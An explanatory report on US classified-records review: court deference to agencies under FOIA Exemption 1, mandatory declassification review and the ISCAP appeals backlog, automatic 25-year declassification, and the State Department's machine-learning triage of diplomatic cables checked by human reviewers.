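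Requesters who accuse an agency of classifying records for a forbidden reason face the same presumption. The journalist Nick Turse argued that the military had classified information to hide errors or violations of law, or to avoid embarrassment. *Turse v. DOD* (2025), the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, reports that a federal judge said a requester must offer evidence of bad faith or evidence that contradicts the classification, and acknowledged that this is difficult.

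### The mosaic argument in court

*Halperin* shows how courts apply the mosaic argument to details that look harmless. The lawyers' names and fees in the CIA's legal bills revealed little alone, but the court compared each piece of intelligence to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle. A foreign intelligence service that knew which lawyer the CIA had paid, and how much, might trace a covert transaction.

The Supreme Court endorsed this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the case about research for the MKULTRA program. The CIA wanted to withhold the names of universities as well as individual scientists. The Court agreed that an observer who knew the institution might work out who had done the research. It quoted an earlier ruling that what seems trivial to the uninformed "may appear of great moment" to someone with a broad view of the scene. The Court concluded that judges should defer to intelligence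 officials, who have the broad view that judges lack. *Sims* concerned Exemption 3, but courts have applied its reasoning to Exemption 1 and several others.

The argument can be sound. In a 2017 case, the State Department withheld names from an alphabetical list of countries, explaining that a well-informed reader could guess a missing country from its place in the list. The judge could follow that inference and test it against the list.

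Courts have a much harder time testing an inference that depends on what a foreign intelligence service already knows. The agency need not identify the other information that the inference relies on, and often could not without revealing secrets. The argument also has no obvious limit, since almost any fact could be useful to someone who knows enough. An earlier executive order expressly covered information that would be harmful "in the context of other information". Perlin notes that the 2009 order does not contain that phrase, but courts still accept the argument.

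An agency can withhold a sentence even if the facts in it are already public. *Jason Leopold v. United States Department of Justice*, a 2017 D.C. Circuit decision, concerned a redacted legal paper. The judges read the classified material and found that some of the redacted sentences contained only disclosed facts or pure legal analysis. They upheld the redactions because releasing those sentences would tend to reveal the nature of the secrets next to them.

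### When the secret is already public

Official acknowledgement can defeat an otherwise valid exemption as well as a Glomar response. The D.C. Circuit set the test in *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), and Henderson applied it in *Krikorian*. The public information must match the withheld information, be as specific, and have been released through an official and documented disclosure.

Krikorian had found an unclassified State Department publication that resembled a partly blacked-out draft of the magazine article. The publication contained everything the department had released from the draft, plus additional text. The appeals court told the trial judge to compare the two documents. If the additional text matched the blacked-out text, the department would have already acknowledged what it was withholding.

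The test is hard to meet because a requester must show that public information matches text they cannot read. It is easiest to meet when the secret is a single fact, as when an agency refuses to confirm or deny that records exist. In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had requested records about the use of drones to kill people. The CIA replied that it could not confirm or deny having any, because the answer would reveal whether it was interested in drone strikes.

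The ACLU pointed to three public statements. President Obama had answered a question about drone strikes in an online forum. His counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, had said in a speech that the United States used drones against members of al-Qaeda. Leon Panetta, while Director of the CIA, had praised the precision of strikes in Pakistan. None of the three said that the CIA operated drones, but the ACLU only had to show that officials had disclosed the fact the CIA was protecting, which was whether the agency had an interest in drone strikes. The D.C. Circuit found that they had, since an intelligence agency whose Director discussed drone strikes in public plainly had some records about them.

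The CIA then had to account for its records, but the test now required the ACLU to show that officials had disclosed what particular documents said. General remarks about drones were not specific enough. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit upheld the withholding because the ACLU could not point to any withheld information that officials had already disclosed.

Even a President's public statements may not declassify information. After President Trump tweeted about ending payments to Syrian rebels, the *New York Times* argued that he had declassified the existence of a covert program. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed in 2020, finding his statements too vague. It added that it knew of no authority for the idea that a President can declassify information inadvertently.

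An agency's own publication is stronger evidence against its refusal. In a suit over the Trump administration's rules for lethal strikes abroad, the Defense Department refused to say whether the rules existed. But it had released a report on a deadly ambush of US soldiers in Niger. Judge Ramos (2020), in *American Civil Liberties Union et al v. Department of Defense et al*, held that the report made the department's Exemption 1 claim "illogical and implausible".

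### How often requesters win

One study that Perlin cites covers the courts in Washington from 1974 to 2012. Requesters won fully or partly in 6 of the 163 trial court decisions on Exemption 1, or 3.7%. This low success rate does not prove that judges are too deferential, since the agencies might have been right to refuse.

Perlin tried to separate the two explanations by testing whether the quality of the government's evidence affected the result. She read federal decisions on Exemption 1 issued after President Obama signed the current classification order in December 2009, taking all those she found from outside the D.C. Circuit and a random sample from within it. She counted a decision more than once if it dealt with several sets of records, and counted successive rulings in the same case separately, which produced 106 entries.

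She then scored the affidavits, together with any Vaughn index, from 0 to 3. Affidavits that merely repeated the executive order or asserted that disclosure would cause damage scored 0, while those that described a concrete harm and explained how release would cause it scored 3. She scored them without looking at who had won, and chose the higher score when in doubt. If the agency had also filed a secret affidavit, she scored the agency's evidence as high as possible. Ten Yale students scored a sample without knowing the purpose of the study, and their average scores matched hers.

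| Quality of the government's evidence | Entries | Court upheld the secrecy | Court asked for more or did not decide | Court rejected the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85%) | 4 | 2 |
| All | 106 | 84 (79%) | 17 | 5 |

*Source: Perlin; totals added.*

Courts rejected the government's claim in only 5 of the 106 entries, none of them from the D.C. Circuit. They upheld it in about three-quarters of the cases with clearly inadequate evidence. Using a statistical model, Perlin found that the outcome was not significantly related, in the statistical sense, to the quality of the evidence, the level of classification, private review by the judge, secret affidavits or the party of the President who had appointed the judges. She concludes that most courts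 "simply rubberstamp" the executive branch's claims. However, 39% of the submissions were clearly adequate, which counts against the common complaint that agencies file little except boilerplate.

The finding about inadequate affidavits is more convincing than the claim that quality makes no difference. The government won 85% of the time with the best evidence and 76% with the worst. With only 21 cases in the weakest group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size or larger. The scores are also partly subjective, the sample underrepresents the D.C. Circuit, and repeated rulings in one case are not independent.

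The study also understates what lawsuits achieve because Perlin left out cases in which the government voluntarily released more records. Agencies sometimes do that to avoid a ruling or because a lawsuit makes them review the records again. The *Washington Post* obtained the hostage rescue documents this way. Requesters who sue may therefore get more than the government's five outright losses suggest, though the study can't show how much more.

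Courts also defer to agencies over records that aren't classified. Another study, by the law professor Paul Verkuil, found that courts upheld agencies in 90% of all FOIA cases, and in 89% after he removed those on Exemption 1, which covers classified records. In other kinds of cases, courts uphold agencies' decisions about 60% to 70% of the time.

### Where requesters have won

The best-known victory on the merits is *Weatherhead v. United States*, which concerned a two-page letter from the British government. In 1994 Britain extradited Sally Croft and Susan Hagan, senior members of a religious commune in Oregon, to stand trial for conspiring to murder a US Attorney. The Home Office then wrote to the Justice Department about the extradition, and Croft's lawyer, Leslie Weatherhead, requested the letter. The State Department consulted Britain, which objected that releasing the letter would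 set a precedent. The department classified it as Confidential only after that objection.

The trial judge at first ordered the letter's release because he found the government's affidavit inadequate. A second affidavit did not persuade him, but he agreed to read the letter in private. He wrote that after reading it he "knew without hesitation or reservation that the letter could not be released", and that he could not explain why without revealing its contents.

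The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed him in 1998 by two votes to one. The majority held that the government had to show some harm from releasing this particular letter before it deserved any deference, but its affidavits described only the general harm of breaking a diplomatic confidence. The judges also read the letter and found it "innocuous". The dissenting judge objected that nobody had contradicted the diplomats' affidavits and that the court was substituting "its own geopolitical judgment" for theirs.

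In *United States of America v. Leslie R. Weatherhead*, Waxman, Ogden and colleagues asked the Supreme Court, on behalf of the government, to restore a letter's secrecy. They argued that releasing the letter would do harm by betraying Britain's trust, whatever it contained, and that requesters would take their cases to the least deferential court. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the appeal in 1999, but the government released the letter to Weatherhead before the argument. The Court then vacated the Ninth Circuit's ruling because nothing remained to decide, so later requesters could not rely on it as precedent.

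Both sides can cite this case. The trial judge and the appeals court read the same two-page letter and reached opposite conclusions, which suggests that judges cannot always gauge the danger of release reliably through private review. But the government had told the courts that release would damage relations with a close ally, and the government itself then released the letter.

The D.C. Circuit has been less willing to let judges disagree with officials about harm. In 2013 it reversed a trial judge who had ordered the US Trade Representative to release a document on its position in trade negotiations. Requesters are more likely to win when a judge can find a flaw without predicting how a foreign government will react. In 1987 the same court ruled against an agency that had kept information secret for more than 35 years. The executive order then in force set a presumption of declassification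 after 20 years, and the agency had shown only that it followed the right procedures.

In a current case, the ACLU and two other groups sued to obtain the legal opinion behind the Trump administration's lethal strikes on boats in international waters. The government argued in a May 2026 brief that Exemption 5 covers the whole memo, as confidential advice to the President, and that Exemptions 1 and 3 cover only portions of it (U.S. government, 2026). At a June hearing, the groups urged the judge to read the memo, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo Trump Administration Claims Justifies its Illegal* (2026). The court later rejected most of the government's reasons for secrecy, according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

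### The argument over deference

The main argument for deference is that judges don't know enough to predict the harm from disclosure. A judge sees a few documents and has no staff of intelligence analysts, while the officials who classified them may know which sources are at risk and what an adversary has already learned. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about security clearances, the Supreme Court doubted that any "outside non-expert body" could review such predictions. It also traced the power to classify to the President's role as Commander in Chief. Some lawyers conclude from this that the Constitution limits Congress's power to tell judges to intervene.

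Judges also defer to agencies because wrongly releasing a record can do more lasting harm than wrongly withholding it. Once a source's name is released, nobody can take it back, and the source may die. The public may still get a wrongly withheld record years later. A cautious judge will therefore side with the agency even when its case is only fairly good.

Critics reply that expertise does not make agencies impartial. Officials face blame for harmful disclosures but rarely for needless secrecy, so they tend to classify too much even when they act in good faith. Courts normally correct for one party's bias by letting the other party challenge its evidence. But in these cases the requester cannot see the records, question the officials or read the secret affidavits. If the judge also declines to probe the agency's claim, nobody outside the agency tests it.

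Judges can review classification claims rigorously without making national security policy. The President sets the criteria for classification, and under FOIA judges only check whether a record meets them. Some of those checks need little special knowledge. A judge can tell whether an affidavit discusses the document in question, whether a paragraph contains only legal reasoning, or whether a newspaper has already printed the text. The argument for deferring to agencies' expertise is strongest for predictions of harm, but it does not justify accepting an affidavit that offers no real explanation.

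The argument from unequal harms has a similar weakness. A judge who considers how severe a harm would be, but not how likely it is, will almost never order a release, because a severe enough harm can outweigh any benefit of disclosure. Perlin proposes that agencies state how likely the harm is as well as how serious. Judges could then question the estimate without revealing the secret, although an agency could inflate it and judges would have little to compare it with. Other reformers would require judges, or a special court, to read the disputed records in every Exemption 1 case. Judges can already ask for better affidavits under existing law. Appeals courts in New York, Washington and California did so in the 1990s, when they rejected FBI affidavits that described general risks without connecting them to the documents at issue.

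## Mandatory declassification review and the appeals panel

A person who wants a particular classified record can ask for a mandatory declassification review (MDR) instead of using FOIA or going to court. If the agency refuses, the requester can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), a group of senior officials from several agencies. Judges defer to agencies partly because they lack the national security expertise that the panel's members have. The panel has released at least part of most documents it has reviewed, but it decides so few appeals that a new one could wait for decades.

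### Asking for a review

Section 3.5 of Executive Order 13526, which ISOO publishes in full, provides for mandatory declassification review of classified records of any age. The request must describe the record well enough for the agency to find it with reasonable effort. According to *Mandatory review for declassification* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, agencies can turn down requests for broad types of information or for a whole series of files. A journalist could request the Air Force's test report on the new radar by title and date, but not everything it has on the radar's performance. The requester has to know that the record exists, perhaps because another document cites it or the agency once released a heavily redacted copy.

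The order excludes several kinds of information:

- information from the sitting President and Vice President, their staffs, commissions the President has appointed, and White House offices that only advise and assist him
- CIA operational files that are exempt from search under FOIA
- information that is the subject of a pending lawsuit
- manuscripts and other material that people with secrecy agreements must submit for government review before publication

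Intelligence agencies can also reject requests from anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident. An agency that has reviewed the same information within the past two years does not have to review it again, but the requester can appeal the earlier decision.

The agency has one year to decide. If another agency created the record, the request goes there first. Reviewers are supposed to read the record line by line, release any declassified parts that still make sense on their own, and give a reason for each deletion. The agency can still withhold declassified information that another law protects. The CIA could declassify a memo, for example, and still delete its employees' names under the CIA Act.

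An agency can also give a Glomar response to an MDR request if the existence of the record is classified. The panel upheld two such refusals by the CIA in 2026, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)*, a running log of the panel's decisions. It had received one appeal in fiscal 2013 and the other in fiscal 2019.

A requester who is refused has 60 days to appeal within the agency. The agency should normally rule within 60 working days but can take longer if it explains why. After a final refusal, the requester has another 60 days to appeal to the panel. The eCFR's *Appeals of agency decisions denying declassification under mandatory review provisions* also allows a direct appeal if the agency has not made an initial decision within one year or ruled on an internal appeal within 180 days. Agencies rarely answer within the year, according to LLRX, an online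 journal on legal research, so most requesters could skip the internal appeal.

The 60-day limit also applies to direct appeals, and it is easy to miss. In December 2023, ISCAP (2023) rejected a late appeal from a man who had filed through the news site MuckRock. He had appealed to the FBI in August 2021. When the FBI's 180 days ran out in February 2022, he gained the right to appeal to the panel and had until that April to do so. The panel did not hear from him until 20 months later.

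### How the panel decides

President Clinton created the panel in 1995. The National Archives, ODNI, the National Security Advisor and the Departments of Defense, Justice and State have one member each, and the President chooses the chair. The CIA may send a seventh voting member when the panel considers information that originated at the agency. The director of ISOO is the panel's executive secretary, and ISOO's staff prepare the cases.

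ISOO's *32 CFR Part 2003-ISCAP Bylaws* (2012) requires at least five members to attend a meeting and a majority of those present to overturn an agency's decision. If six members attend and split three to three, the record therefore stays classified. An abstention has the same effect as a vote to uphold the agency's decision. The voting rules do not bar members from voting on appeals against their own departments.

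The National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019), a presentation to requesters and government reviewers, describes how the panel decides an appeal. Staff obtain the records from the agency and compile a briefing book. Representatives of the member agencies then discuss the appeal, consult specialists and compare the records with what the government has already released. Finally, the members vote to uphold the agency's decision, reverse some or all of it, or return the case.

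A panel ruling to declassify binds the whole government, but the head of the losing agency has 60 days to ask the President to overrule it. The information stays classified in the meantime. President George W. Bush gave intelligence agencies a veto over the panel's decisions in 2003, and the 2009 order removed it, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time.

The order gives requesters little chance of challenging a ruling in court. It establishes the panel solely to advise and assist the President, and makes decisions "committed to the discretion of the Panel, unless changed by the President". Federal law uses similar wording for agency decisions that courts cannot review. A requester who loses can still file a FOIA request for the same record and sue if the agency refuses.

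### Choosing between MDR and FOIA

A requester cannot seek the same record through both FOIA and mandatory declassification review (MDR) at once. If a requester tries, the agency must ask them to choose one. If they do not choose, the agency treats the request as a FOIA request, unless the record is subject only to MDR.

| | FOIA | MDR |
|---|---|---|
| What a requester can seek | Agency records of any kind, if reasonably described | Particular classified records, including papers of former Presidents |
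| Deadline for a first decision | 20 working days | One year |
| Internal appeal | At least 90 days to file; 20 working days to decide | 60 days to file; normally 60 working days to decide |
| Who reviews a final refusal | A federal judge | ISCAP, whose ruling the President can overturn |
| What that reviewer usually relies on | The agency's sworn explanation | The record itself |

FOIA suits someone who does not know exactly which records exist, or who also wants unclassified records. MDR is more useful to a historian who has found a gap in an archive, especially in a presidential library. For instance, MDR covers the White House papers of Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, which are outside FOIA.

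Neither FOIA nor MDR is reliably fast. When an agency misses its deadline, a FOIA requester can sue and a judge can order the agency to process the request, while an MDR requester joins the appeals panel's queue.

Requesters who get a decision do much better before the panel than in court. From 1996 to 2019, the panel reviewed 3,168 documents, releasing 32% in full and 43% in part. In the study of Washington's trial courts, requesters won at least partly in 3.7% of Exemption 1 decisions. The figures are not directly comparable, since one counts documents and the other counts rulings, and the documents before the panel may be older and less sensitive. Still, the large gap fits the difference in method. A judge usually asks whether the agency's explanation is plausible, while the panel asks whether the information still needs protection.

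The panel will not hear an appeal while a federal lawsuit over the same information is pending, or for two years after a court has reviewed that information. This applies no matter who filed the lawsuit, so one person's FOIA case can block another person's appeal.

### A high release rate and a very long queue

The panel has become slower as its backlog has grown:

| Fiscal year | Appeals received | Appeals decided | Documents decided | Pages decided | Appeals pending |
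|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 87 | 49 | 212 | 1,998 | 221 |
| 2018 | 106 | 37 | 145 | 1,037 | 1,250 |
| 2019 | 60 | 24 | 88 | 465 | 1,286 |
| 2024 | 34 | 14 | 33 | 436 | about 1,200 |

In 2019 the National Archives blamed delays on a government shutdown, a small staff, tight budgets and constraints at other agencies. According to LLRX, the pandemic also closed many of the secure rooms where officials must read classified records. LLRX counted 400 appeals for which the panel was still waiting for an agency to send the documents, including 290 from before 2018.

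The Information Security Oversight Office reports that in fiscal 2024 the panel closed another 44 appeals without a ruling because they did not meet its requirements or the requester had withdrawn. At 14 decisions a year, the panel would need about 86 years to decide the 1,200 appeals then pending. If it also closed 44 appeals a year without a ruling and received 34 new ones, as in 2024, the queue would shrink by 24 appeals a year and take about 50 years to clear.

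Even the 50-year estimate holds only if few people file appeals. If 60 arrived each year, as in fiscal 2019, the queue would grow by two a year. The panel also can't count on requesters to withdraw, since none did when its staff asked them in 2019 whether they still wanted a ruling.

The few rulings in fiscal 2024 mostly favored release. The panel declassified 20 documents in full (140 pages) and 6 in part (258 pages), and kept 7 classified (38 pages). The page counts do not show how much of the partly declassified documents remained blacked out. In one appeal, the panel released in full Kennedy Library records on US involvement in Laos in 1961 that had been entirely classified. Another appeal covered 18 Defense Intelligence Agency documents about Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War. The panel had received these two appeals in fiscal 2014 and 2015.

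These results suggest that agencies protect some information longer than necessary, but they do not mean that most refusals are wrong, because requesters choose which refusals to appeal and the panel chooses which appeals to hear. According to the National Archives' *ISCAP Appeals Status Log*, age is only one consideration. The panel may favor a first-time requester or an issue it has not ruled on before, and it fits short, simple appeals between complicated ones.

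Delay also raises the release rate. An agency may correctly withhold a document that the panel correctly releases ten years later. In other cases, the agency never made a decision for the panel to overturn. The rate also varies a good deal from year to year, and in fiscal 2019 the panel upheld secrecy for 41 of 88 documents.

The appeals panel's 2026 decisions show how unpredictable the wait can be. On August 31, the panel released 38 documents from the files of Louis Nichols, an assistant to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, in an appeal it had received in fiscal 2008. Around the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, it released records about the attacks and ruled on two related appeals from fiscal 2022 and 2023.

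### Who files the appeals

A few people filed most of the pending appeals. When LLRX counted 1,195 of them in 2024, Allan Johnson, a retired Air Force officer and historian, had filed 424. William Burr of the National Security Archive, a private research group, had filed 269, and the author Peter Pesavento had filed 127. These three had filed 69% of the pending appeals, and the 15 most frequent requesters had filed 88%.

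Most of the 15 are historians, academics and authors, who can tolerate the delay better than others. LLRX concludes that the length and complexity of the process largely keep journalists from using it. The appeals may therefore reflect what historians want to read more than which secrets matter most to the public now.

Experience seems to help requesters obtain material from the panel. The National Archives listed the three people who received the most material from the panel between 2015 and 2019, and Burr and Pesavento were two of them. The panel released at least part of 363 of the 412 documents it reviewed for the three, or 88%, compared with 75% for all requesters since 1996. Part of that difference is inevitable, because the list included only people who had received a lot. But frequent requesters also know which records exist and what the government has already released about them.

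A limit on appeals per person would shorten the queue. LLRX raises the idea but notes that researchers could reasonably object, since a single request can take a decade or more. A limit would also penalize the people who have done most to show that old secrets no longer need protection. The panel's preference for first-time requesters is a milder solution, though it pushes some of the oldest appeals further back in the queue.

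### The August 2026 changes

The panel could have a large effect despite deciding few appeals if agencies applied each ruling to similar records. According to LLRX, they largely did not. The panel published the documents it declassified but no real explanation of its reasoning, so requesters had to keep appealing over the same kinds of information.

ISOO Notice 2026-05, issued on August 17, 2026, tries to change this. The panel's staff will look for appeals that could set a precedent, so that one ruling on a category of information can settle several cases. Agencies must apply the panel's rulings in their own reviews and tell the panel about other pending appeals that a ruling might affect. Requesters can also point out these connections. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) also says staff will ask agencies to confirm that they have updated their classification guides to match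 the rulings, and its inspectors will check.

Requiring confirmation is an improvement, because the duty to follow the panel's rulings had little force when nobody checked. But ISOO examined only nine of the government's many guides in fiscal 2024. Unless it inspects far more, it will have to accept most agencies' confirmations without checking them.

The notice also lets the panel vote to send back to the agencies the 600 or more appeals that are pending because an agency missed a deadline. An agency that had not made an initial decision gets another year, and one that had not ruled on an internal appeal gets another 180 days. Each also gets 30 extra days to allow for the panel's notification. The appeals stay on the panel's docket, and staff track their progress.

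Sending cases back to the agencies is probably an improvement for a requester far back in the queue, because the agencies' 97 or so MDR staff can review many records at once, while the panel decides about one appeal a month. LLRX had already argued that one year is too little time for agencies and that direct appeals could flood the panel. It proposed making requesters wait two years before appealing directly, and sending cases back has much the same effect.

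A requester near the front of the queue could lose out by having to wait again for an agency that has already ignored them, instead of getting a ruling from a panel that usually releases at least some material. If the agency then refuses, they will still need the panel. Agencies should also have been working on these requests already, since ISOO told them in 2013 to keep processing requests after an appeal to the panel.

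Sending cases back to agencies will not clear the queue by itself. Even if agencies resolved every returned case, the panel would need more than 40 years to decide the remaining roughly 600 appeals at 14 a year. To finish them in ten years at that rate, ignoring new arrivals and closures, the panel would have to settle about four appeals with each ruling. This may be possible if the most frequent requesters have filed many appeals on related subjects.

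The first of the new deadlines for agencies is in 2027. The Information Security Oversight Office's notice includes no penalty for missing them.

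## Automatic declassification and the growth of digital records

Automatic declassification opens far more pages than mandatory review and does not require anyone to request a record. But agencies review records before the 25-year deadline to find exempt information, and they now create digital records much faster than their staff can read them.

### The 25-year rule and its exemptions

President Clinton introduced the automatic declassification rule in a 1995 order, which set an April 2000 deadline for permanent records made before 1975. The White House later postponed the deadline to the end of 2006. David (2007) called the program a mixed success in *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*. Agencies were reviewing records that had sat in vaults for years and declassifying a fairly large share of them.

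The current rule, section 3.3 of Executive Order 13526 (2009), declassifies records of permanent historical value on December 31 of the year they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. If the Air Force finished the radar's test report in March 2026, the report would become unclassified at the end of 2051. Other records can stay classified until the agency is due to destroy them.

An agency head can exempt specific information if its release "should clearly and demonstrably be expected to" do one of nine things:

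1. identify an intelligence source, reveal a relationship with a foreign intelligence service, or weaken an intelligence method that is in use, available or under development
2. help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction
3. impair US code-making or code-breaking
4. impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in a US weapon system
5. reveal war plans that are still in effect, or parts of old plans that current ones reuse
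6. seriously harm relations with a foreign government or current diplomacy
7. impair the government's current ability to protect the President and others under guard
8. seriously impair current emergency plans, or reveal current weaknesses in systems, installations or infrastructure
9. violate a law, treaty or international agreement

This test is stricter than the one for classifying information in the first place, which requires only that damage "could" reasonably be expected. Several of the grounds also apply only to things that are still current. The Air Force could exempt the radar's range under the fourth ground in 2051 only if the technology was still state of the art.

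The agency must propose each exemption at least a year before the deadline, with an explanation and a new date or event for declassification. ISCAP, the appeals panel, can reject or shorten the exemption, and the agency head can appeal to the President.

An agency can also propose to hold back a whole series of files if its information "almost invariably" falls within the nine grounds. The National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification* calls this a delay, not an exemption, because the agency must normally set a date no later than 50 years after the records' creation. Agencies can also use shorter delays, holding a block of related files until its newest record turns 25, or taking up to five more years for media that are difficult or costly to review.

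| Age of record | What can stay classified |
|---|---|
| 25 years | Information within the nine grounds, and whole series that ISCAP has not rejected |
| 50 years | The identities of human sources, key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, and other specific information in "extraordinary cases" |
| 75 years | Specific information whose exemption ISCAP has formally approved |

The White House's *Classified National Security Information*, a summary of the 2009 changes, says the order established for the first time that no record may stay classified indefinitely. The order requires a declassification date or event for nearly every exemption, but it sets no age after which ISCAP must refuse an exemption.

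Agencies sometimes plan for an exemption decades in advance. The order lets them write approved exemptions into their classification guides, so that an employee can mark a new document to stay secret for more than 25 years. In fiscal 2023 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) found that some agencies without the authority to do this had guides that allowed it.

### Why people still review the pages

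Unreviewed records are automatically declassified at the deadline, so an agency must find any secrets it wants to keep before then. Reviewers often use a pass-fail method, in which one exempt passage keeps the whole document classified. A single sentence about a radar's range could therefore keep a long test report written in 2026 classified for 50 years.

Many records also contain information from other agencies. As with a FOIA request, the Air Force's reviewer cannot decide alone on the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) assessment quoted in the test report. The reviewer flags it before the deadline, and the National Declassification Center, which the 2009 order created within the National Archives, refers it to the DIA. If the DIA does not decide within one year, its information in the record is automatically declassified. Agencies that run their own central referral facilities have three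 years to decide on referrals from each other.

A page that mentions the work of three agencies may need three reviews, and someone has to read the page to learn which agencies to ask. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) has tried to limit the number of referrals. It reports that in fiscal 2024 it published a list of the agencies that have approved exemptions and may receive referrals.

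Nuclear weapons information requires a separate check. The Atomic Energy Act protects it, so the 25-year rule never applies to it, but old military and diplomatic files can contain it without the right marking. In 1998, Congress became concerned that agencies were releasing this information by accident and required trained reviewers to examine records page by page before release, unless the agency determines that the records are highly unlikely to contain it. Records may therefore need human review even when no agency wants to exempt them.

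### How many pages agencies declassify

The program was most productive at the start, when agencies had decades of old files to open. They declassified 204 million pages in fiscal 1997 (ISOO, *1997 Annual Report*) but only 28 million in fiscal 2004 (ISOO, *Report to the President 2004*). Output then recovered somewhat. INFOdocket's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017) gives the figures for fiscal 2016.

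| Fiscal year | Pages reviewed | Pages declassified | Share declassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 87.2 million | 36.8 million | 42% |
| 2016 | 102.2 million | 43.9 million | 43% |
| 2017 | 83.8 million | 46.0 million | 55% |
| 2022 | 437.8 million | 78.2 million | 18% |

*The figures for 2015 to 2017 include a small number of pages from other review programs. The 2022 figures cover automatic declassification alone, and count only pages declassified in full.*

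In its report for fiscal 2017, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) called even the 55% rate "unacceptably low". It blamed agencies' guidance, which favored secrecy, rather than individual reviewers, who were probably applying that guidance correctly. Records that are not declassified at 25 years have to be reviewed again at 50, and ISOO could not estimate how many were waiting. It concluded that automatic declassification needed "a major overhaul".

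The page counts then stopped, along with ISOO's counts of classification decisions. In September 2018, Mark Bradley, then ISOO's director, told agencies in *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics* (2018) not to submit the form that supplied both. *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, pointed out that the next annual report had 12 pages instead of 69 and no page counts for declassification.

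ISOO's *2022 Annual Report to the President* (2023) again includes page counts. In 2022, agencies declassified 78.2 million pages in full and 1.5 million in part through automatic declassification, and exempted 128.8 million. They neither declassified nor exempted another 229.4 million, more than half the total. Some of those pages were probably waiting for another agency to answer a referral. By comparison, mandatory declassification review released about 179,000 pages in full or in part.

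The 2022 total is hard to compare with earlier ones. The equivalent of 389 full-time employees worked on automatic declassification that year, so each would have had to review about 4,500 pages every working day. Agencies must have handled many of the pages in bulk, relied on other staff or counted differently than before. The reports for fiscal 2023 and 2024 give no page counts for automatic declassification, so the public cannot tell whether the program is speeding up or slowing down.

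ISOO still publishes staff numbers. The declassification workforce fell from 2,058 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2022 to 1,384 in fiscal 2024, but the number working on automatic declassification barely changed, from 389 to 390. The cuts were mostly to staff doing other work, such as declassification required by a law or regulation, where the number fell from 147 to 38.

### Why digital records overwhelm the reviewers

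Nextgov's *How petabytes are crushing the security classification system* (2019) covers a report in which Bradley warned that the government was by then creating petabytes of classified and other controlled data every month. At the State Department's conversion rate, one petabyte holds about 6.5 billion pages, more than 60 times the number all agencies reviewed in fiscal 2016. Much of this data has no permanent value and will never need a 25-year review, but even a small fraction of it would be more than agencies can read.

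Jeffery Charlston, who led the State Department's program for reviewing old records, wrote in Perspectives on History (2023) that his reviewers could process at most eight million pages a year, or a little over one terabyte. President Clinton's library holds about 4 terabytes of digital records, George W. Bush's 80 and Barack Obama's 250. The department would need about 200 years to read everything in the Obama library at that rate, although only part of it requires State's review.

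Diplomatic cables, the formal messages between embassies and Washington, are the first large set of digital records to reach the 25-year deadline for automatic declassification. The State Department was reviewing just over 100,000 cables a year in 2023 and expects to have more than 650,000 a year to review by 2030, when cables from 2005 turn 25.

Email will be harder to review than cables, which have a consistent format and come with data on their subject and origin. Emails are far less structured and have attachments. An agency can sometimes exempt or clear a whole series of paper files because they all concern one subject. A single decision will be harder for a mailbox, which may contain lunch plans, a draft treaty and a forwarded CIA report, and the agency will probably have to make many more referrals to other agencies.

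ISOO's *2021 Annual Report to The President* (2022) predicted that agencies would probably never review most of the digital records they were creating. A year later, Bradley urged the President to end the current system. He thought most of these records would more than likely never be declassified.

In principle, automatic declassification should remove a record's classification even if nobody has reviewed it. But agencies have good reasons not to publish unreviewed records, which could contain nuclear weapons information, personal details or other material that separate laws protect. A record can therefore be declassified but remain unavailable to the public.

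### The State Department's machine-learning review

In October 2022 the State Department began testing whether software could do much of the declassification review of cables. Its data scientists trained a model on the decisions human reviewers had made about cables from 1995 and 1996. The model's decisions on more than 78,000 cables from 1997 matched those of human reviewers about 96% of the time, an official told Government Executive (2023).

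The model scores each cable from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles cables that reviewers declassified or exempted in the past, without understanding what it says. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with two cutoffs. The software marks a cable for declassification if it scores below 0.10 and for exemption if it scores above 0.90, and people review everything in between. The department can choose how much risk to accept by adjusting the cutoffs, since moving them outward sends more cables to people.

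The department first used the system on all 121,536 classified cables from 1998. It needed 20 minutes of computing time for work that would have taken the staff a year. Reviewers then checked samples of its decisions, and the data scientists used the corrections to retrain it:

| | First run | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Marked for declassification | 60% | 91% |
| Marked for exemption | 1% | 1% |
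| Left to people | 39% | 8% |
| Reviewers agreed with declassification | 99.9% of 1,587 checked | 99.5% of 2,037 checked |
| Reviewers agreed with exemption | 86.9% of 1,427 checked | 58.1% of 405 checked |

*Source: Stehle and colleagues.*

Stehle and colleagues attribute the 58.1% figure to reviewers who had misread the department's guidance. It did little harm because people checked every cable that the software marked to stay classified. In the end, the department declassified its own information in 98% of the cables, and people reviewed only about 20% of all the cables.

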